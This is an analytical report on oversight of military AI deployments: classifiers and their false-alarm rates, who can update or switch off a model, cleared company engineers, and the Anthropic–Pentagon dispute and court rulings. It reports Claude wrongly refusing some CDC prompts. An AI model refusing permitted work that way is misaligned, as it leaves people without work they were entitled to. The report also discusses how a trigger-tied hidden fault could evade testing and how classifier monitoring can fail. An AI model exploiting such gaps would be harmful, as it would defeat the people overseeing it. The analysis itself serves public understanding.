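Khlaaf also worries that private corporations make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including decisions about the guardrails on a state's military use of AI. Her concern therefore applies to OpenAI's full discretion as well as to a model with few safeguards.

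### The same request for two purposes

Suppose someone at a military base gives a model a list of the base's civilian employees and a second list of names, and asks who appears on both. The request and the correct answer would be the same whether the second list contained people who drank from a contaminated well or people who signed a petition against a war. In the first case the user is probably trying to get them to a doctor, but in the second the user may be monitoring Americans for their politics.

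A classifier can use information beyond the request itself, which might include a file's title, the user's office or earlier messages. The word "petition" would be a strong clue. But if the lists contain only names, they don't reveal the user's purpose. The system could require users to state their purpose, but it couldn't check the answer.

OpenAI's contract makes this problem worse because its restrictions depend on facts that rarely appear in a request, such as the Department's intent or whether a policy requires human control. OpenAI says its deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers. Classifiers can help by finding suspicious requests, but they can't establish that the other requests comply with the restrictions.

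Classifiers work better when the text is dangerous regardless of who asks for it, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Much of the best published evidence concerns this kind of text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic built to protect Claude. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get prohibited answers from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported a 0.05% refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

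These are good results, though they come from the company that built the filters. The ordinary traffic also came from the company's usual customers, who seldom ask about detonators or troop movements. The same filter would probably raise more false alarms on a military network, where soldiers and intelligence analysts often ask about both.

### A million requests a day

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a military network handles a million requests a day, 10 of which are prohibited. The classifier correctly flags 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

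It then catches 9.5 prohibited requests on an average day and misses one about every two days. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990 requests, or about 5,000, so only about one in 530 flags is for a prohibited request.

If each flag blocks a request, the system stops about 5,000 permitted tasks a day to prevent fewer than 10 prohibited ones. Commanders would soon demand looser filters, with good reason. If each flag only creates a record, the work continues, but someone has to read the records. At two minutes each, reading 5,000 records takes about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, who all need security clearances.

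A more accurate classifier, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, would reduce the number of false flags to about 500, which two or three people could read. Raising the threshold for a flag also reduces false alarms, but the system then usually misses more real cases. If detection fell to 70%, three prohibited requests a day would get through instead of one every two days. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many permitted tasks to interrupt for each prohibited one the system catches.

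Reviewers can learn more by counting the flags from each office than by reading them one at a time. Suppose all 10 prohibited requests come from one office that sends 40 requests a day. At the original error rates, that office gets nearly 10 flags a day, while an innocent office of the same size gets about one every five days. The difference would be obvious within a week. This works only if the classifier can recognise the prohibited requests from their text and the person counting the flags is allowed to see which office each one came from.

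## Where the model runs and who can change it

A company that wants to run a classifier or count its flags needs access to the machines that hold the model. Whoever operates those machines can copy the logs, load a different version of the model or cut the power.

Frontier models run in four main kinds of place. The table shows who normally holds each power, though a contract can assign some of them differently.

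| Place | Who can read the logs | Who can install a new version | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | The company, unless the contract restricts it | The company, unless the contract fixes a version | The company |
| A government-accredited cloud run by another firm | The host and the customer | The host, with the customer's approval | The host or the customer |
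| An isolated classified network | The Department and cleared staff of the host | Cleared staff, after the Department approves | The Department or the host |
| Field equipment | Whoever holds the equipment | The unit or its maintenance contractor | The unit |

A company can replace a model overnight and close an account in seconds if the model runs in its own cloud, but it depends on the host if the model runs in another firm's. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

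An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so someone has to carry each new model in. A cloud company such as Amazon may still run the data centre for the network. If the model runs on a vehicle or drone, even the Department may have to wait until the equipment comes back to get the logs.

The customer can also stop using a model, but this is harder for some systems than others. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The government's personnel office then blocked Claude immediately, while the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the Department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Removing a model from a web portal can take an afternoon, but a targeting system may need months of testing with a replacement.

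### The server-link objection to cloud-only deployment

OpenAI relies on where its models run both for monitoring and for one of its red lines. It promises cloud-only deployment, in which the model runs in data centres and users connect over a network. It rules out edge deployment, in which the model runs on equipment in the field. The company argues that its contract therefore could not permit fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment".

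There is a good engineering argument for controlling a drone with software on board rather than a large model in a distant data centre. An enemy can jam the drone's radio link, and a weapon that has to keep fighting without the link can't depend on a remote model. A large model also needs more computing power than a small drone can carry, and it takes time to answer, which makes it poorly suited to steering a drone through trees after a moving soldier.

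But a weapon can be autonomous even if some of its software runs elsewhere. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy by whether an operator still has to act, not by where the computing happens.

Suppose a drone circles over a road and sends pictures to a server. A model there compares the vehicles with a description of a missile launcher, picks one and sends back its position. A small program on the drone then steers the drone into that vehicle. Nobody reviews the choice. If the server takes three seconds to answer, a drone at 100 km/h covers about 83 metres and a truck at 60 km/h covers 50. That delay would ruin the attack if the server had to steer the drone. It matters much less if the drone's own program keeps the truck in view while the server decides, and hardly at all if the launcher is parked.

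American crews have flown armed drones by satellite for more than two decades, so the necessary links exist. The Kherson outage showed how badly such a link can fail, so a military preparing to fight Russia or China would have good reason to prefer onboard software. A server link may be good enough against an enemy that can't jam the signal.

OpenAI's claim is therefore too strong, since a model that runs only in the cloud could still choose a drone's targets over a server link. That design would still have to meet OpenAI's other safeguards, although the conditional weapons clause might not apply to it.

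Keeping the model on a server still makes its use easier to monitor and stop. Ten drones that each send a picture every five seconds would produce 7,200 requests an hour, at intervals no human analyst would keep. Anyone watching the logs could spot that pattern and ask what the machine was doing. They could also stop the service for every drone at once, which would be impossible if each drone carried its own copy of the model.

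The contract clauses that OpenAI has published don't mention the cloud, so the public has only the company's description of this limit. OpenAI doesn't specify whose data centres it uses. To run and update the classifiers on a classified network, as it says it does, OpenAI would need either cleared staff on that network or an approved way to send changes in. In either case, the Department could delay a change unless the contract guarantees OpenAI access. An amendment could add edge deployment, perhaps for a harmless purpose such as translating speech on a ship with a poor connection.

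### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

The lawsuits over Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation produced unusually detailed evidence about what a developer can do to a model after delivering it. In a memorandum dated March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also worried that Claude would "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

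Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on March 17, saying it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told a court that the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

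Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises them, Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Department or a main contractor. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the Department's prompts. The model is also static, meaning it doesn't learn from use or change on its own. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ramasamy described an air-gapped system (one with no outside connection) that Anthropic can't update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action.

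Ramasamy's declaration also describes a monitor on Claude Gov that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. This conflicts with TheZvi's report of classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. If both accounts describe the same deployment, the declaration is the better evidence.

Ramasamy had a strong reason to play down his employer's power, since the government was calling that power a threat. But the Department offered no evidence against his account, even though it had a strong reason to contradict him and was well placed to do so because it tests the models and controls their deployment.

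The government changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, dated March 24, dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk in new versions. A later government filing stated that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Anthropic kept pressing the point and told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access".

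The government had abandoned the claim for Claude Gov in the appeals case too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That concession doesn't extend to every version of Claude. If an agency uses the commercial model on Anthropic's own servers, the company can change it or cut it off, as any online service provider can.

Anthropic's defence also implied that it couldn't enforce its two bans by technical means, because it couldn't see prompts or stop the model. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Isolation also meant that if Claude Gov wrongly refused an urgent request during an operation, Anthropic couldn't fix it quickly, even if its chief executive wanted to.

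Anthropic did keep its power to shape the model through training before delivery. Michael told CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built in, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. This is a better argument than the kill-switch one, because a refusal that Anthropic trains into a model stays there on any network. In September the appeals court found that Claude's training could constrain the Department even if Anthropic had no later access, Mondaq reports. But every developer that trains its own models has the same power, including those that replaced Anthropic.

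### Approving and replacing a version

The dispute over "updates" was partly about what the word meant. A software company can update a program with a small patch that changes a few lines. Ramasamy explained that to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

The Department then decides whether to accept the replacement. Together with the cloud providers, it runs security tests, gives the model prompts that resemble real tasks, and compares the answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation. The new model goes into use only after approval, and the government did not contest that the Department controls the timing.

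This procedure makes it technically possible for the Department to keep an old version. A static model on a classified server keeps working after its developer releases a better one, although the licence may set an end date. A developer that hosts the model in its own cloud can retire an old version when it chooses, unless the contract prevents it.

There are good reasons to keep an old model. An intelligence team may have spent months learning where it makes mistakes, and a replacement that is better on average may fail in places where the old one was reliable. But an old model also keeps its known faults. Hegseth's demand for the newest commercial models within 30 days of release favors replacing old models and leaves little time to test new ones.

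The tests matter because the government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model, one with a hidden fault. The court replied that the Department had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a fault. That was a sound answer in the lawsuit, but it doesn't establish whether the tests would detect the fault.

Suppose testers give a new version 2,000 prompts chosen to resemble its daily work. If a fault affects one request in 100, they should see it about 20 times. If it affects one in 100,000, they have only about a 2% chance of seeing it. Someone who hid a fault on purpose would tie it to a trigger the testers were unlikely to try, such as a particular place name. Testing is therefore good at catching a general decline in the model but poor at catching deliberate sabotage.

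Other companies' models share that weakness. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If hidden faults justify removing one supplier's model, the Department needs some other reason to trust the rest, such as a supplier's record or access to its training process.

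Replacing a model also changes its safeguards, because the new version has its own trained refusals in place of the old one's. A separate classifier can stay, but its threshold may no longer suit the new model's answers. The integrator's standing instructions also stay, but the new model may follow them differently. A restriction in the contract still applies to a new version from the same company, but not necessarily to a model from a different supplier.

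When the Maven targeting system moved from Claude to Grok and ChatGPT, for example, it lost Claude's trained refusals. A tester who checked only whether the new models produced good target summaries would not have learned which requests they refused. To find out, the Department would need to run the same permitted and prohibited requests on the old and new models. The companies and the Department haven't published any contract term that requires this comparison.

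### Open weights and state hosting

A customer can avoid most of these disputes by using an open-weight model. The developer publishes or hands over the trained parameters, so the customer can run the model on any suitable machine, keep it indefinitely and retrain it. The developer receives no logs and cannot recall the copy.

The May 2026 agreements for classified networks include Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection, which has promised open-weight models. The detailed terms of their agreements aren't public, so either company might also supply hosted services or engineers, which would give it more influence.

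Open weights resolve almost all of the Department's original complaint about Anthropic. No executive can switch off a model that soldiers run on their own servers, and nobody can replace it without their knowledge. If it refuses too many requests, the Department can retrain it without asking the developer. The model could still contain a hidden fault from its original training, since having the parameters doesn't show what each one does, but the Department could test the model for as long as it liked.

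The same freedom removes the company as a check. An open-weight developer can't promise cloud-only deployment, because the holder can copy the model onto a vehicle or drone with enough computing power. It also can't maintain a filter that the holder has deleted. The licence may forbid some uses, but the developer would probably learn of a breach only from a leak. The Department would have to supply its own safeguards and the engineers to maintain them.

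Open-weight models also weaken the effect of OpenAI's promise. The Department could use ChatGPT in a data centre to analyse intelligence and put a smaller open-weight model on the drone. OpenAI's own model would stay off the weapon, which may be all the company can reasonably promise.

France offers another way for a state to keep control. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of some models and keeps others private. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement, and the models are to run on French infrastructure. A framework agreement sets general terms for later orders, so the arrangements may vary between systems.

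Hosting the model on "French infrastructure" protects the ministry from a foreign cloud company or government cutting off the service. But the phrase could mean either the ministry's own servers or a French firm's data centre, so it doesn't establish who can change the model. If the ministry runs the servers and decides when to install new versions, Mistral has about as little power over a deployed model as Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If Mistral runs them, the ministry is at least dealing with a company under French law, but Mistral can read logs and withdraw the service unless the contract forbids it, much as an American company can in its own cloud.

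## What security-cleared company staff can see and stop

A log records what a user asked and what the model answered, but not what officers did next. A company employee working beside them might know, and OpenAI counts such employees among the protections for its red lines. It promises "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers helping the government", with safety and alignment researchers who also hold government security clearances "in the loop".

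"In the loop" could describe at least four jobs. In debates about autonomous weapons, a human in the loop is usually someone who must act before the weapon fires. OpenAI doesn't claim that its researchers have to approve anything, though a reader familiar with that usage might suppose so.

| Job | What the employee can see | What the employee can stop | Public evidence that OpenAI's staff do it |
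|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and adapting the system | The work of the office that uses it | Only their own help | Released contract text and the company's own account |
| Reviewing flagged use | Requests that a classifier has marked | A forbidden use, if they may block or report it | The company implies it but gives no details |
| Advising on safety | Whatever officials and colleagues show them | Nothing directly | The company's own account and press reports |
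| Approving or halting an operation | The plan and its purpose | The operation | None |

The evidence that cleared company staff review flags is indirect. OpenAI says it can verify compliance with its red lines, which suggests that somebody reads what the classifiers flag. On a classified network, that person must have a security clearance, but they might work for the Department rather than OpenAI. A busy network could also produce thousands of flags a day, far more than a few researchers could read.

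OpenAI's account fits an advisory role better than one with authority to stop operations. OpenAI says the researchers will "help improve systems over time", and it twice describes staff in the loop as "additional assurance" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. As a response to a breach, it mentions terminating the contract but not an employee stopping an operation.

Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed a power to halt the AI system, but the Pentagon would have held it. TheZvi, citing under secretary Emil Michael, quotes a proposed clause under which the Pentagon would "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system…as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers regarded the last two words as a loophole. Without them, the clause would have required military officers to keep the ability to shut the system off, but it still wouldn't have given Anthropic that ability.

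### Engineers at combatant commands

The best evidence of what OpenAI's staff do comes from the contract amendment of February 27, 2026. According to The Intercept, which obtained a redacted copy, OpenAI will embed engineers within the military to help government employees set up and use its AI system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations, such as Central Command for the Middle East.

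The engineers' stated purpose is to help the government's users. The unredacted text doesn't include looking for misuse among their duties, though the blacked-out section on oversight might. The phrase "can be deployed" permits OpenAI's engineers to be present, but it doesn't guarantee them a place at any particular command or access to the logs once they are there.

From the beginning, the Department wanted the companies' staff to help build AI workflows. When it made OpenAI's first award in 2025, it said that access to "top tier talent" was critical for building workflows that would increase the force's "lethality" and efficiency, according to DefenseScoop. The mission briefings in the 2025 agreements serve the same purpose, since they cover what the military needs from developers rather than how soldiers have used the model.

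Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and the military, told The Intercept that the contracts show engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The amendment does allow this kind of close work, since a company engineer could be based inside a wartime headquarters, but it doesn't establish what the engineers have worked on. "Warfighting support" could mean ranking targets or scheduling fuel deliveries.

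### Clearances and secrecy

The government decides which company staff get access to classified work. A company first needs a facility clearance before it can do such work. Anthropic received one at the top-secret level after 18 months of vetting by a Pentagon agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Each employee then needs a personal clearance and permission to see a particular programme, which officials grant only to people who need the information for their work.

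The government can also withdraw clearances, which lets it remove the staff a company relies on to monitor the government. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have rarely questioned a refusal since. Anthropic told the court that the government had consistently given its staff the clearances they needed, so this power doesn't seem to have mattered in the dispute.

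Suppose an engineer with a top-secret clearance is helping a command's logistics office predict which spare parts it will need, while another team at the command uses the same model to choose targets under a more restricted programme. The engineer can't read that team's logs or enter its room, and may not know the team exists. The company could truthfully report that it had a cleared engineer at the command, even though that engineer couldn't monitor the targeting work.

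Secrecy then limits what the engineer can pass on. People with clearances sign a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information, and breaking it can be a crime. They can't share the information with colleagues who lack the clearance or the need to know, even their boss. Google's cleared employees on Project Nimbus faced a similar rule. An OpenAI engineer who saw a command compiling a list of protesters might therefore be unable to tell the executives who could terminate the contract.

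The engineer could lawfully go to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the Department, or to a congressional committee with the right clearances. These channels work best for evidence of a crime or an abuse of office. If the use was lawful and only crossed a company's red line, an inspector general might find nothing to investigate.

A contract could fix part of this by naming a cleared executive entitled to hear such reports and stating what the company may do about them. Large defence contractors already have cleared managers. OpenAI hasn't published a term of this kind.

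### Helping a mission and policing it

Suppose a security-cleared engineer spends six weeks getting a model to match intercepted messages with aerial photographs. It works, and the commander praises her to her employer, which hopes to renew the contract. Then she notices that some of the messages came from Americans. If she reports this, she may lose the project, the trust of people she has come to like and possibly her clearance. She may also be reporting her own work, since she wrote the model's instructions. Even an honest engineer could decide that somebody else has probably checked.

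Other fields separate these jobs for this reason. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. OpenAI's division between engineers who help the government and researchers who work on safety is a step in that direction. It would be more useful if the researchers could choose which logs to read and reported to someone who wasn't responsible for winning the next contract. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether either is true.

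Engineers who are present can still learn things that no remote monitor can, which is a good argument for having them there. In the earlier examples, an engineer in the office might have heard someone mention that a list of names came from a petition, or known whether analysts had checked the 60 launchers before the officer approved them.

Officers are also more likely to take advice from an engineer they know. If she warns them that the model confuses two towns with similar names, they have good reason to listen because they want to strike the right target. That warning could prevent more harm than a clause in a usage policy. A company would lose this influence if it protected its staff's independence by keeping them away from officers.

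Having engineers on site might also explain why TheZvi reports that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, while the court found that the company had no direct view of the Department's use. Both could be partly right if users showed engineers some queries on government machines but the company received nothing at its own offices. In that case, the engineers had access only as a courtesy, and the Department could end it at any time.

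### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The military accessed the model through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, the integrator. Public accounts don't establish what Claude did, which could have been anything from translating documents to helping plan the raid.

An unnamed senior administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* said an Anthropic executive contacted a Palantir executive after the raid to ask whether it had involved Claude. The official thought the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot". Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly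 technical matters".

That exception leaves room for a misunderstanding. An Anthropic employee could have asked Palantir how Claude had performed as a technical question, and someone at Palantir could have taken it as a complaint. The official also had a motive to describe Anthropic as meddlesome, since the Pentagon was then threatening to drop the company for insisting on limits. Even in the official's account, listeners inferred the disapproval. TheZvi reports, partly from private sources, that Anthropic had no problem with the raid.

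The official's story suggests that Anthropic knew very little. If its executive had to ask Palantir whether Claude was involved, then the company had not found out from its engineers or logs. The Department might also object to such questions. Anthropic says it never asked, but the official treated the alleged enquiry as an offence in itself, and it became part of the quarrel that ended the relationship. Another supplier's staff might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask.

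### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of American operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, according to an Amnesty International report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. In June, Amnesty International USA reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill that would limit Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation.

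In the wider campaign, Central Command reportedly kept using Claude, including for "target identification", despite President Trump's order the day before to drop Anthropic. Manson and Chang (2026) report in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that Claude and other AI tools in Maven help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams work at once and planners may have picked some targets long before the war.

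Nobody has publicly established whether Claude had any connection to the school. When Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used," explaining that the company didn't have access. He added that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision had been "obeyed here".

The Next Web objects that Amodei couldn't know whether the principle was obeyed if he didn't know how the military used the model. That is fair if the principle requires a person to have checked the target properly. But Anthropic's ban concerns weapons that attack without a person in control, and a crew fires a Tomahawk on orders. Amodei could therefore infer that nobody had broken the ban, whatever Claude had contributed. His inference is probably right, but it isn't very reassuring, because a human would still have made the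 final decision even if a model had wrongly listed the school as a military building and a tired officer had approved it.

Secrecy also makes Amodei's answer hard to interpret. If a cleared Anthropic engineer had seen Claude's part in the strike, the engineer might not have been allowed to tell him, and he couldn't have repeated it in a television interview. Anthropic's lawsuit is ambiguous in the same way. In *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the complaint describes the Department as "reportedly using Claude" in its most important missions. A company might write "reportedly" because it knows only what the press has reported, or because it can't confirm classified facts. The court's findings make the first explanation more likely.

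This ignorance matters for safety as well as for the company's reputation. If Claude did misread a photograph or rely on an old map, Anthropic would need to know to correct later versions. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the manufacturer's engineers usually join the official investigation because they understand the machine. A contract could give a developer's cleared staff the same role after a suspected AI error. They would see the relevant prompts and answers only after the operation, so they couldn't interfere with it. The companies would have a conflict of interest, as aircraft manufacturers do, so the Department would have to run the inquiry.

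### Who makes operational decisions

The companies don't claim a right to approve missions. In early March 2026, days after OpenAI announced its classified agreement, Sam Altman told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* attributes the remark to a person familiar with the matter, who also said Altman told staff that the Department would listen to OpenAI's expertise on how to apply the technology but didn't want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

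The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* gives a blunter version of Altman's remarks. He reportedly said that employees might think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Both reports rely on an unnamed source, possibly the same one. The main phrase is fairly credible because the reports agree on it, and nothing in OpenAI's published account of the contract contradicts it.

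Amodei has taken much the same position in public. On February 26, while refusing the Pentagon's terms, he wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Two days earlier, Hegseth had told him that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Google's reported contract disclaims such a veto. Anthropic wanted to rule out two kinds of use in advance, which is different from judging each mission as it comes up.

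OpenAI's control over its safety stack makes this distinction harder to maintain. Suppose a headquarters asks a model to rank a list of launchers for a strike, and a classifier blocks the request by mistake. A cleared OpenAI engineer on duty can lift the block. Lifting it would help the strike go ahead, and waiting for advice from California would delay it, so she would affect the operation either way, although Altman told staff that such decisions aren't theirs. The company could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which kinds of request to block and telling its engineers to apply those rules regardless of the mission. OpenAI's published clauses contain no rule on who may lift a block during an operation, or how quickly.

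## What happens when company and government disagree

OpenAI's cleared researchers could conclude that a military command is using a model to track Americans, while the Department's lawyers maintain that the work is lawful foreign intelligence. OpenAI's published account mentions one remedy for a breach, terminating the contract, which the company doesn't expect to have to do. The agreement may contain milder remedies in passages OpenAI hasn't published.

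### Remedies under the contract

Terminating the contract ends the permitted work along with the forbidden work. If the command uses the model for 40 tasks and OpenAI objects to one, termination also ends the other 39, one of which might be translating warnings about attacks on American troops. The company would lose revenue and whatever view its staff had of the work. The Department knows this, so a threat to terminate isn't very credible except over something extreme. A right to suspend one office or one kind of task would be more useful. A company that runs its own classifiers can come close to that by blocking the disputed requests.

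The effect of termination also depends on where the model runs. On an isolated network, the installed copy keeps working, so the company has to rely on the Department to remove it. If the Department kept using the model, the company could probably sue only for money, because federal law generally limits patent and copyright owners to compensation when the government uses their products without permission.

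The government can end a contract more easily than the company can. Under most ordinary federal contracts, it may terminate "for convenience", meaning whenever it suits the government and without proving a breach, but the supplier has no such right. The government then pays for the work done and some of the supplier's costs. In "other transaction" agreements, the parties negotiate their own exit terms, and the Department and OpenAI haven't published theirs.

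Ordinary contracts also have a dispute procedure. The supplier submits a claim to the government's contracting officer and can then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. It normally has to keep working in the meantime. That rule suits disputes over invoices better than disputes over how the military uses a model. A company that believed the military was crossing a red line would have to keep supplying the model until the dispute was decided, which could take more than a year. Other transaction agreements generally fall outside this system, so the parties write their own procedure, often a series of talks between increasingly senior people.

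Anthropic seems to have proposed a faster process. According to a declaration by Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that officials would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" in the memorandum that justified the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

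Both descriptions of the offer are understandable, since a ban with exceptions gives the military more freedom than a ban without them, but an officer who has to call a company during a battle is asking its permission. The parties could have agreed on the exceptions beforehand, or let a commander act first and explain afterwards.

The pressure on Anthropic came mostly from powers outside the contract. If no compromise worked, the Department could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. It is unclear whether the Department ever formally terminated its direct agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Department cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

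### The February ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 until March 4, 2026. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told them to accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If they refused, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it.

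Hegseth also warned that the Department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. The law, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders.

Nobody knows whether that would have worked, because the government never tried it. Using the Act to order faster delivery of an existing product is more familiar than using it to remove a term from the licence. An order to retrain a model to stop refusing would mean demanding a product the company doesn't make. Anthropic could also have argued that the government was forcing it to build something it considered unsafe.

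One of the two threats implied that Claude was indispensable, and the other that its maker was a danger. Both can be true, and an army that depends heavily on a product has more reason to worry about who controls it. But the threats are still hard to reconcile, because forcing Anthropic to supply more of Claude would have made little sense if Hegseth believed the company might secretly sabotage it. The California court later treated the threat to compel supply as evidence that he did not believe this.

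Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access that the Department wanted.

### The presidential ban and the March designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that time.

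A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between its military customers and Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Even a government that wanted to stop using the model immediately could not do so, and the same difficulty makes termination a weak threat for the company.

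Civilian agencies reacted within hours. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the personnel office announced they were ending their use of Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

The formal paperwork came after Hegseth's post. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday, March 2, one business day later. Hegseth signed the designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

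Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk Anthropic posed had grown "over the course of the DoW's contract negotiation", first because it insisted on limits beyond those set by law, then because it allegedly wanted an approval role, then because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He added that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

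Hegseth relied on two statutes that Congress wrote eight years apart. Both let the Department exclude a supplier from certain purchases, but they define the risk that justifies exclusion differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it |
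| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the presidential ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation, leaving it in force while the court considered the challenge. In the order, as quoted by the Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Department obtains vital AI during a war.

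### The California ruling

Judge Lin's final ruling set aside the section 3252 designation for several independent reasons, the first being that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit the law's definition. Congress wrote the law after warnings that suppliers could slip counterfeit or malicious code into military systems, and the Department's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin concluded that the law targets covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and refused to change them. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

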